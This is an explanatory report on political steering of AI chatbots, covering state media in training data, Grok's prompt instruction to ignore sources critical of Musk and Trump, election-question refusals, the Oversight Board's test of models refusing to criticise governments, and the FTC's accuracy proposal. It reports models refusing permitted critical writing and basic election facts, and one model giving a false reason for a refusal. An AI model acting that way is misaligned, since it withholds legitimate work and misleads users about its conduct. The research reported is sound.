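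In their comparison of languages, each model refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, as the training-data explanation predicts, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If missing Chinese text were the whole cause, asking in English should have reduced refusals more. However, developers of Chinese models may also have used less English material about dissidents, so the result doesn't rule out a role for training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes the same general point that a model's region affects its training data, languages and moderation policy together, and that outsiders have trouble separating them.

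Release timing also suggests that regulation may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models based on a version released before the 2023 Measures took effect. But its university origins could also explain the difference, and one early model is too little evidence to establish how the law affected the others. Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

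Pan and Xu quote the regulator's own account of a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI. The CAC reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies, including 360, had improved their models' accuracy in blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This confirms that officials pressed companies to change both their data and their filters. It also shows that "accuracy" can mean success at blocking a topic, whether or not the blocked statements are true.

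The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much of the restriction comes from each of the two sources that Liu and colleagues distinguished, the service's filter and the model's training. This matters to anyone who builds on these models, because a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights leaves the filter behind but keeps any restrictions from training.

### State media in American models

The training-data explanation also matters outside China, because censorship that changes what is on the internet can affect any model that learns from the internet, including one whose developer has never dealt with the CAC. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026).

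The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for runs of five words that matched Chinese state media. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of those in the collection, matched articles that the state had scripted or curated. That was roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3–10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages, so they had probably learned from state media too.

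To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a report for Fortune, writes that after 64,000 documents the retrained model called China democratic and used the Party's term "people's democracy", while the original model called it an autocracy.

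The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov gives the results by model:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
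|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |

The team has since repeated the comparison with current models, and all of them still gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's main language than in English if its press was less free, with little difference where the press was free.

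The Llama experiment is strong evidence that state media can shift a model, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the result. It is weaker evidence about how much state media shifted Claude or GPT-4o. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, and articles concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same articles scattered among billions of others. The difference between languages could also come from other Chinese writing, including sincere praise of the government, or from how the companies tuned their models in each language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that could distinguish censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. It found signs of censorship bias in every model tested, which supports the general finding but leaves the cause uncertain.

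Osmonbekov points out that neither Waight's work nor the Oversight Board's separate study of refusals in American models shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. The American developers seem to have introduced a pro-government lean unintentionally. They collected a large amount of Chinese text, which leaned towards the government because the government controls much of what people can publish. Filtering out every state newspaper would reduce the lean, but it would also remove many accurate reports about floods, football and railway timetables, some of which may exist nowhere else.

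## When have companies filtered views through their accuracy tools?

Chinese law explicitly requires companies to apply political standards alongside accuracy standards. Elsewhere, companies rarely admit to filtering views, so the evidence comes from published prompts, internal emails and patterns in the answers. Five episodes since 2021 have left enough evidence to examine. Four involve xAI, Truth Social, Facebook and Google, and the fifth is a large test of ten models from six developers.

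Some of that evidence can distinguish repurposing from drift, but in several cases the outcome looks similar and the mechanism is unknown.

### Grok's instructions about sources

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, several X users spotted a new instruction in the chatbot's system prompt, which xAI lets anyone read. The instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI and was then one of Trump's closest allies.

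Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved. When Fortune asked Grok about Musk for the same article, Grok answered that he did amplify disinformation.

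Operators often tell a chatbot to ignore unreliable sources, which is usually a sensible way to improve accuracy, but the xAI instruction selected sources by their conclusion. Under it, Grok had to ignore even a careful article documenting ten false posts by Musk, but could use a careless one that called him truthful. A grounding check would then reject the accusation as unsupported, because the pages that supported it had been excluded. The instruction also protected only two people, so Grok could still use sources that accused their opponents of the same thing.

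This is repurposing, because somebody wrote an instruction aimed at a particular conclusion. It's less clear who wanted it. Babuschkin's account is plausible, since a company that wanted to hide such a rule probably wouldn't put it in a prompt that anyone could read. Even so, one employee was able to change the sources behind Grok's answers without anyone else's approval.

xAI's later instructions are harder to grade. In about May 2025, the company told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July, it added the instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that Musk had complained about Grok "parroting legacy media" and about its use of Rolling Stone and Media Matters. After the July change, a user shared an answer in which Grok cited the conservative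 Heritage Foundation and called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift that users noticed to the new prompt.

A defender could reply that the July line covers opinions, not facts, and applies to Fox News as much as to the New York Times. Journalists' opinions can be slanted, and a chatbot that repeats them as findings isn't being accurate. But the line covers only the media, not think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation, which has a political programme. The instruction was certainly deliberate and may well have moved some answers to the right, but one shared answer isn't enough to show that it suppressed a view.

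The earlier instruction caused xAI more trouble. In July 2025, Grok began producing Nazi messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, reports that xAI blamed an update that told the chatbot not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" or be too afraid to offend. The company said it had mistakenly made Grok too likely to repeat extremist views.

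xAI took its distrust of established sources further that October with Grokipedia, though Grok still drew on the New York Times more than on any other news outlet in its answers about the 2026 Senate races.

### Truth Social's short list of outlets

Trump Media, which owns Truth Social, launched Truth Search AI in August 2025 with technology from Perplexity. A Perplexity executive promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations", according to eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity*. Reporters noticed something unusual through those citations.

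For Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), a reporter put the same seven questions to Truth Search AI and Perplexity's free public site at about the same time. Six were about politics, such as whether Trump lost the 2020 election and what crimes he was convicted of, and the seventh was whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. Its other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public site cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others, and the two tools had no source in common.

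Perplexity's spokesman first told the Washington Post that Truth Social had restricted the sites its tool could use, then said only that it probably had, because Perplexity can't see how customers set up the product. Trump Media's spokeswoman called the Post's reporters partisan hacks. Perplexity's search filter currently accepts up to 20 entries, either all to allow or all to block, according to documentation from TanStack, which makes programming tools. If a similar limit applied in 2025, Truth Social was probably using a list of permitted sites, because blocking 20 sites would still have left many others with information about *The Naked Gun*.

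The list seems to have had surprisingly little effect on the answers. Axios found them mostly similar to the public site's. Harwell found that Truth Search AI called tariffs a tax on Americans, said that nobody had stolen the 2020 election, and described the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments as a possible conflict of interest. Asked to name the best president, it reported that Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living one, and cited Fox News. (It added that conservative commentators often chose Trump.)

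Android Authority's *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025) asked both tools about the successes and failures of the previous administration's economic policies, a question with more room for interpretation. Perplexity's paid version used as many as 20 sources, while Truth Search AI used far fewer, nearly all conservative, yet the reviewer saw no significant bias in either answer. The reviewer also found that Truth Search AI got the president's approval ratings badly wrong, possibly because it relied on so few sources.

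Trump Media doesn't appear to have made the tool more favorable to Trump since. Mediaite's *Truth Social's New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* describes a test by The Bulwark, an anti-Trump news site, in which the tool still contradicted him on tariffs. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Very Own Truth Social AI Evaluates His Interview Transcripts* reported that the tool had rated the president's interviews "below average" when a YouTuber asked several models to estimate his IQ from them.

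Most of these questions have well-documented answers, and Fox News reports them too. Limiting the sources to a few outlets would matter more for a claim such as "raising the minimum wage reduces employment among young workers", because partisan outlets can choose which studies to cover. Truth Social probably chose its sources deliberately, but nobody has confirmed how, and the tests didn't find a view missing from the answers, so this case belongs with those whose mechanism is unknown.

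### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Facebook's rule on the origin of COVID-19 predates today's chatbots, but its withdrawal is the clearest case of a company dropping an accuracy rule because the claim had become contested. It is also the only one of the five cases with internal emails that explain it.

*An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page that Facebook kept updating, records how the company began and then stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook extended the list of claims it would remove as debunked. The new entries included the claims that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than vaccination, and that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Facebook could close accounts and groups that repeatedly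 shared them. On 26 May, it announced that it would stop removing the claim that the virus was man-made, citing ongoing investigations and advice from health experts. The announcement came as President Joe Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin (Fortune, 2021).

When fact-checkers rated a claim false, Facebook usually added a warning to the post and showed it to fewer people, which employees called "reduce and inform". It had reserved removal for COVID-19 falsehoods that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the disease. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on around 40 million posts, an average of about 10,000 posts per article, partly because software searched for copies of debunked stories. Finding copies this way is useful when the fact-checkers are right, but it also applies their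 mistakes to many more posts.

#### What the emails show

In July 2021, Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, asked colleagues why the company had removed the claim that Covid-19 was man-made instead of demoting or labelling it. One replied that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and added, "We shouldn't have done it". Reason (2023) reported that the exchange became public two years later, after the Republican congressman Jim Jordan and the Wall Street Journal obtained the emails. According to a longer excerpt of the reply in the Post Millennial, a right-wing site, Facebook had removed four claims that several fact-checkers had labelled false, even though it had not determined that they would cause harm.

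The House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024) includes an email to Mark Zuckerberg from early June 2021. The email attributes the February change to public pressure and "tense conversations" with the new administration, and calls having to reverse it "a bad outcome". Zuckerberg replied that the company often regrets compromising its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction".

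The document is a staff report from a Republican-majority committee that accuses the Biden White House of coercion. The emails are good evidence of why Facebook's employees thought they had acted, but weaker evidence of what officials wanted. None of the emails quoted about this decision contains a request from an official to remove claims about the virus's origin. The committee's staff call the change pre-emptive and conclude that Facebook, unsure what would satisfy the White House, removed more than it needed to. According to Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressed the company over COVID-19 content, but that the decisions to remove posts were the company's own.

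#### Drift, with help from outside

Facebook also treated two claims as one. A laboratory could have engineered the virus, or a natural virus that it was studying could have escaped. The published rule banned only the first claim, but the June email to Zuckerberg describes Facebook as having removed the "Wuhan lab leak theory", which covers both. The second claim was always harder to call debunked, because evidence that a virus evolved naturally doesn't show where the first person caught it. By 2023, the FBI and the US Energy Department considered a laboratory incident likely, while other American agencies disagreed.

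The evidence fits drift better than repurposing. The label was going out of date, and pressure on the company led it to remove claims it would normally have put a warning on. Critics can reasonably call this repurposing, because employees admitted removing claims to satisfy an outside demand. But the employees understood that demand as a request to remove more falsehoods, and fact-checkers had told them this claim was false. The emails don't show anyone trying to protect a favoured theory of where the virus came from.

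If Facebook had labelled the claim as usual instead of removing it, the label would still have been wrong by May, but readers could have seen the claim and judged the objection for themselves. According to the June email, Facebook drew much the same lesson and was moving all claims that fact-checkers had repeatedly rated false from removal to "reduce and inform". But in August 2021, the company tightened its vaccine policies again, which an internal email attributed to continued criticism from the administration.

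### Chatbots that wouldn't discuss elections

A company can also try to prevent errors by making a chatbot refuse a whole subject. Before the 2024 elections, Google restricted Gemini so that it answered many questions about candidates and parties by suggesting a Google search, which the company presented as a precaution. The caution was understandable, as Fortune (2024) described that year's US election as a major test for AI search services because of fears about misinformation and invented answers.

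The restriction gave supporters of either party the same refusal, but it also blocked questions with settled answers. In mid-2024, neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden won, and refusing to confirm that makes the result look like an open question. This helps people who deny he won, even if the company only meant to avoid mistakes.

These refusals became public quickly because users could see them, but the restriction outlasted the election. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) cites a March 2025 TechCrunch report that Google was still limiting how Gemini answered political questions.

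By the November 2026 midterms, the leading models were answering election questions. Researchers who asked about all 35 Senate races got answers with citations from Gemini and its competitors, and ChatGPT ranked House candidates in Michigan by their interest in affordability. These results don't prove that Google has lifted every restriction in its consumer app, because researchers often use the developer interface, where the app's filters may not apply.

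It isn't clear whether a keyword list, a classifier or the model's training produced the refusals. They kept information from users, but they targeted a subject rather than a viewpoint, and their effect on any one side is a guess.

### Ten models and their refusals to criticise governments

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board tested whether language models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

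Two of the seven requests asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. The Board made each request five times to each of ten models, in English and from an Australian internet address. Technical failures reduced the 14,000 planned answers to 13,524. A classifier then sorted the answers into refusals and fulfilled requests, agreeing with human reviewers 97% of the time. A flyer that was neutral or praised its target counted as a refusal.

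The models refused 34% of the requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than nine in ten requests involving violence whichever place was the target. The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material that the Board gives for eight of the ten:

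| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's short name for version 4.5) wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and another against King Charles III all five times. It refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. One of its explanations for refusing to criticise Turkey's president was that it doesn't write such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", but its flyers against Trump and King Charles show this was untrue. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write one flyer, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply in Australia.

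#### What could have caused the gap

The Board says it can't determine the cause. It had switched off the separate safety filters that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offer, so those can't explain the refusals. The remaining possible causes are the models' training text, how developers tuned them, deliberate restrictions, or a mixture. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that poor checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. A company-wide policy also seems unlikely at Google, because one of its two models refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none.

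Concern for the user's safety is another possible explanation. The flyer request said there was a protest in, for example, Thailand, but didn't say the user was in Australia, so a model might assume the user could go to prison for handing the flyer out. Most models also refused to write flyers more often than limericks. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. A model's explanation isn't a reliable account of what caused its answer, but these explanations fit the pattern of refusals.

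Taiwan is an exception that neither local law nor danger to the user can explain. Criticising the president there is legal and safe, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Training may have made the model more likely to refuse anything connected with the dispute between China and Taiwan. When DeepSeek's models gave an opinion on China's leaders or institutions, it was favourable 100% of the time for V3 and 84% for R1. The possible cause is more obvious here, because Chinese law restricts what DeepSeek can offer in China.

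Ten places are too few to separate the effect of speech laws from other differences between countries such as Thailand and Chile. The Board's statistical model estimates that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the plausible range is from about 2.8 to 27. Newer models have since replaced several of those the Board tested.

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust that it doesn't control. The Board commissioned an independent review from an advisory firm and says that Meta had no role in the research. Meta's own model had one of the larger gaps, so there is little sign that the funding softened the results. The Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response and got no immediate replies, according to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026). No company appears to have announced a change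 because of the study.

This is the weakest example of an accuracy tool. The Board asked for criticism rather than facts, so there may have been no truth check. The outcome looks like viewpoint filtering, but the mechanism is unknown.

### How far the cases can be counted

Counting Grok's two sets of instructions separately gives six entries:

| Case | Grade | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
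| Grok, February 2025 | Repurposing | Users read the prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Deliberate, but suppression not shown | Users read the prompt |
| Truth Search AI | Unknown mechanism, probably a deliberate source list | Reporters compared citations |
| Facebook | Drift, made worse by pressure | The company announced the rule; Congress obtained emails |
| Election questions | Unknown mechanism | Users saw refusals |
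| Criticism of governments | Unknown mechanism | Researchers ran a large test |

Only one of the six cases is clearly repurposing and only one is clearly drift. Drift may be more common than this suggests, because repurposing is much easier to recognise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies repurpose an accuracy tool 20 times and outsiders discover five of those cases, while 100 tools drift and outsiders discover two. The public record would then contain more cases of repurposing than of drift, even though drift was five times as common.

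Whether a case is discovered also depends on who is looking, and where. Because people could read xAI's prompt, the company faced criticism that it would have escaped if the prompt had been secret, so a more open company can end up with a worse record. The Facebook emails came out because a Republican-led committee investigating a Democratic administration threatened to hold Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress. Similar emails about other governments or parties may exist in companies that nobody has subpoenaed. Reporters are also more likely to test a chatbot owned by Trump's company than one on a bank's website.

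The Oversight Board avoided part of this problem by putting the same questions to ten models, whether or not anyone had complained about them. But it saw only the answers, so it couldn't identify the cause of any refusal. The Facebook emails reveal a cause, but only for a rule that was already notorious. Neither kind of evidence shows how often companies filter views this way. Measuring that would require a random sample of accuracy tools, including the many that have never caused a complaint, and access to their prompts, source lists and training labels.

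## Can a government's demand for accuracy become a demand for a viewpoint?

Facebook's employees felt informal pressure over COVID-19, but governments also put demands for accuracy in writing. The United States does this through purchasing rules and consumer law, and the European Union through its regulation of large online services. Critics accuse both of using these demands to favour a viewpoint.

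The same questions apply to each rule: what it requires, who judges accuracy, what penalty follows, and what protects people who disagree. It also matters whether an official could enforce the rule without first deciding a contested claim, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment among young workers. (Chinese regulators don't have this difficulty, because the state openly decides which positions are acceptable.)

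### What the US government will buy

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models not to favour "ideological dogmas" and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

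One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. This seems to be Google's Gemini, whose image generator did so in early 2024. *AI Transparency*, from the Trump-allied think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that the public found out only because the mistakes were so crude. It adds that there is no objective benchmark for measuring bias in answers about politics and culture. The first point is a good reason to want a rule, but the lack of a benchmark is a problem for any neutrality test, because an official needs something to compare the answers with.

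Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also finds no accepted definition of neutrality. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, proposes one: as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective. An agency could test this without ruling on the dispute by asking people from both sides, much as Community Notes does.

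The order doesn't ask for such a test, and it names ideas it objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Naming them can make the two principles conflict. In many field experiments, employers replied less often to a CV with a typically Black name than to an identical one with a typically white name. A truth-seeking model should report this, but an official who reads the list strictly could treat the answer as dogma about systemic racism.

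In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. The memo mostly requires documents. A vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, a description of the model, a guide for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of bias tests. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents, and an official can check those without taking a position on any political question.

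The agency that buys the model judges whether the vendor complies. A vendor that doesn't comply, and doesn't fix the problem, can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The main protection for dissent is that the order covers only what the government buys. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), accept that an order limited in this way may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose what speech it adopts as its own. A vendor could sell a different version to everyone else, but maintaining two versions is expensive, so the government's preferences may reach other users too.

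### From marketing to deception

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, reached beyond the government's own purchases. It directed the FTC to explain how consumer law applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy", which it approved by two votes to none. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its argument has four steps:

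1. AI companies market their systems as accurate. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the phrases that the FTC collected. Anthropic has described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Users therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for the best answer it can give, within the limits of the technology. The FTC adds that they depend on this, citing a figure that over 90% of users don't check the answers any further.
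3. A company defeats the expectation if it trains or instructs the system to pursue some other aim and doesn't tell users.
4. Under the FTC's usual test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. Hidden steering can meet this test.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the FTC's main example, a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC's theory doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations, because they come from technical limits and not from anyone's choice, though a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. The theory therefore targets repurposing and largely excludes drift.

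A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The FTC wants the disclosure to be prominent, and more persistent the further the system departs from what users would expect, so a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. A company would presumably be safe if it labeled its chatbot "the progressive assistant" on every screen, but might not be if it advertised impartial answers and disclosed the chatbot's politics only once, at sign-up.

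The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register entry still described it as proposed at the end of August, a month after the comment deadline, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

Even a final version of the policy statement wouldn't create new legal duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, another law firm's analysis, calls such statements the FTC's least binding tool. The agency would still have to bring a case, and a court could reject its theory. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, not a fine. But an investigation alone can be expensive, as NewsGuard found in its dispute with the FTC.

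### Why Colorado comes into it

Colorado's original AI law imposed duties on companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended outcomes that leave one group worse off. The FTC is concerned that a company might quietly alter a model's output to even out results, in hiring or lending for example, while still advertising the model as accurate. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats this as potentially deceptive even if the company is only trying to obey state law. The agency argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so the federal law overrides it.

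*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its original law. The FTC acknowledges that the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is materially different but says it raises many of the same concerns. xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A court order stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing either version for now. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked him to reconsider the rules, partly because they left so little time to comply.

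The FTC's own disclosure option weakens its case against Colorado, as Sayyed (2026) argues in a comment published by TechFreedom, a technology-policy group. If a company can obey both laws by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling customers that it has done so, the laws do not conflict. One possible reply, suggested by Arnold & Porter, is that a state law can still be an obstacle to federal law if it pushes companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. That claim is more modest than saying Colorado requires deception, and no court has ruled on it.

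It also isn't clear that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of ignoring more than a decade of research on the subject. If a lender's model underrates reliable borrowers from one group because it learned from too few of them, correcting this makes it both fairer and more accurate. But if two groups repay at different rates, forcing equal approval rates can make the model less accurate. The FTC's argument fits the second case much better, and an investigator would need data on the particular model to know which case applies.

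### The case for the proposal

Much of the FTC's argument is ordinary consumer law. A company that advertises pure orange juice can't secretly add sugar, even though sweetened juice is legal. Under the FTC's theory, a company may sell a left-wing or right-wing chatbot, but it may not sell a chatbot as impartial while steering it. The agency has already brought cases over claims about AI products, including DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Hidden steering is also hard for users to detect. Sayyed criticizes the rest of the FTC's argument but calls the exception for hallucinations a sensible limit.

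The theory could apply to steering in any political direction. Grok's February 2025 instruction protecting Musk and Trump is hard to reconcile with "truth-seeking". Truth Search AI's narrow range of sources is also hard to reconcile with a promise of reliable answers. Neither would be an easy case, because Grok's prompt and Truth Search AI's citations were public. Still, an agency that applied the theory evenly would have to consider both.

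Some commenters support the proposal but want it to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish foreign-policy think tank, calls it an important step in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but says it overlooks propaganda from states such as China, Russia and Iran. FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government. It compares this to the FTC's existing rule that people who endorse a product must reveal hidden connections to the seller.

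FDD points out that its label wouldn't require a company to decide whether the material is true, or to stop citing it. This is a real advantage over a block list. Someone would have to decide which governments are adversaries and which outlets they control, but those are narrower questions than whether a claim is true. (FDD's own list of governments that try to shape chatbots' answers includes Turkey, a NATO member, so they aren't always simple.)

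### Objections to the proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a model has no natural, accurate state for steering to distort. Developers have to tune any model before it is very useful, and tuning means choosing which answers to prefer. The three groups accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but argue that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a model's behaviour as a whole or for a search engine's ranking.

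This is a strong objection to any complaint that a model leans too far from neutral. It matters less if a company has written an instruction to hide one side's studies, because an investigator can compare the instruction with its advertising without needing a neutral model.

The same comment argues that the FTC has no evidence of what users expect. The FTC's statement cites no survey or complaint data, although the agency requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. Marketing also differs between products. Grok is promoted with a promise of "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic promises a safe and accurate assistant, and users may choose between them for that reason. In a case against one company, the FTC could rely on that company's promises, so this point weakens the general theory more than it would weaken a well-chosen case.

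#### Free speech

The most serious objections concern the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The three groups argue that a developer's choices about training and instructions deserve the same protection. They offer a hypothetical that few people would call consumer protection: the FTC announces that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must therefore change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer.

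Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that misleading commercial statements have no First Amendment protection. This argument works for specific promises. If a newspaper advertised that it reported every study on the minimum wage and secretly dropped half of them, readers could reasonably say it had cheated them. The argument is weaker for an implied promise that an entire industry supposedly made, because the FTC would decide both what the promise was and whether a company broke it. ACLU (2026) takes a similar middle position, that some uses of AI involve protected speech and others don't.

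The FTC's examples also lean one way politically. The agency warns about companies that correct "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", but gives no comparable example from the right. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could conflict with Section 5. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that a future FTC could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety, and say they would oppose that too.

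Opposition comes from groups with very different politics. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state rules is harmful, and counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country. But it wants the agency to deal narrowly with state laws that burden interstate commerce, and to avoid "algorithmic speech policing" of its own. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) argue in *Public Comment re* that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if that one still burdens expression.

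In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), Free Press, a media-reform group that often criticises large companies, calls the FTC's proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. The group accepts the agency's earlier cases about false advertising of AI but doubts that the agency is equipped to judge whether a model's answers are true.

These critics think disclosure doesn't remove the problem. A company that had to announce that it puts equity ahead of accuracy would have to accept the FTC's description of its values, even if it sincerely believed that its training made answers more accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to disclose facts instead, such as their existing system prompts. They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Publishing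 the prompt would have revealed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, but it wouldn't reveal a preference that a reward model had introduced during training.

### Disinformation duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services create "systemic risks" and to reduce any they find, but it imposes no general duty to give accurate answers. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public debate and public health. The Act covers disinformation mainly as a cause of these harms, even though much of it is lawful. Harm to free expression is also a listed risk, and companies' countermeasures must be proportionate.

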